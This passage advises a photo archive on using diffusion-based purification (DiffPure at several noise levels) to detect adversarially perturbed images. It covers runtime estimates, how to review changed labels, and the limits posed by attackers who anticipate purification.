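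The archive can't rely on noise estimation because the attack type is unknown. Diffusion purification is the natural choice, and the archive can run it at three noise levels because the perturbation size is also unknown. At DiffPure's 4.13 seconds per image, each run takes about 11.5 hours and all three take about 34 hours. Fitting an untrained network with RIDE, at 140 seconds per image, would take 16 days. If staff suspect blur or stickers, they can select a smaller set of images and run the version of *NAPPure* that covers several distortions.

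The archive shouldn't simply replace the old labels with the new ones. DiffPure lowered one classifier's clean accuracy on ImageNet by just over 12 points, so it must have changed the labels of at least 12% of the clean images. Staff can instead review the photographs whose labels change, which at a similar rate would be at least 1,200 out of 10,000. They could start with those that get the same new label at two or more noise levels. They should compare the original with the recovered image, because Nguyen and colleagues show that purification can turn one object into another.

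A photograph whose label never changes under purification could still have been attacked, since an attacker who expected purification would have chosen a perturbation that still works after it. Running an adversarially trained classifier on the original photographs can provide a second check.
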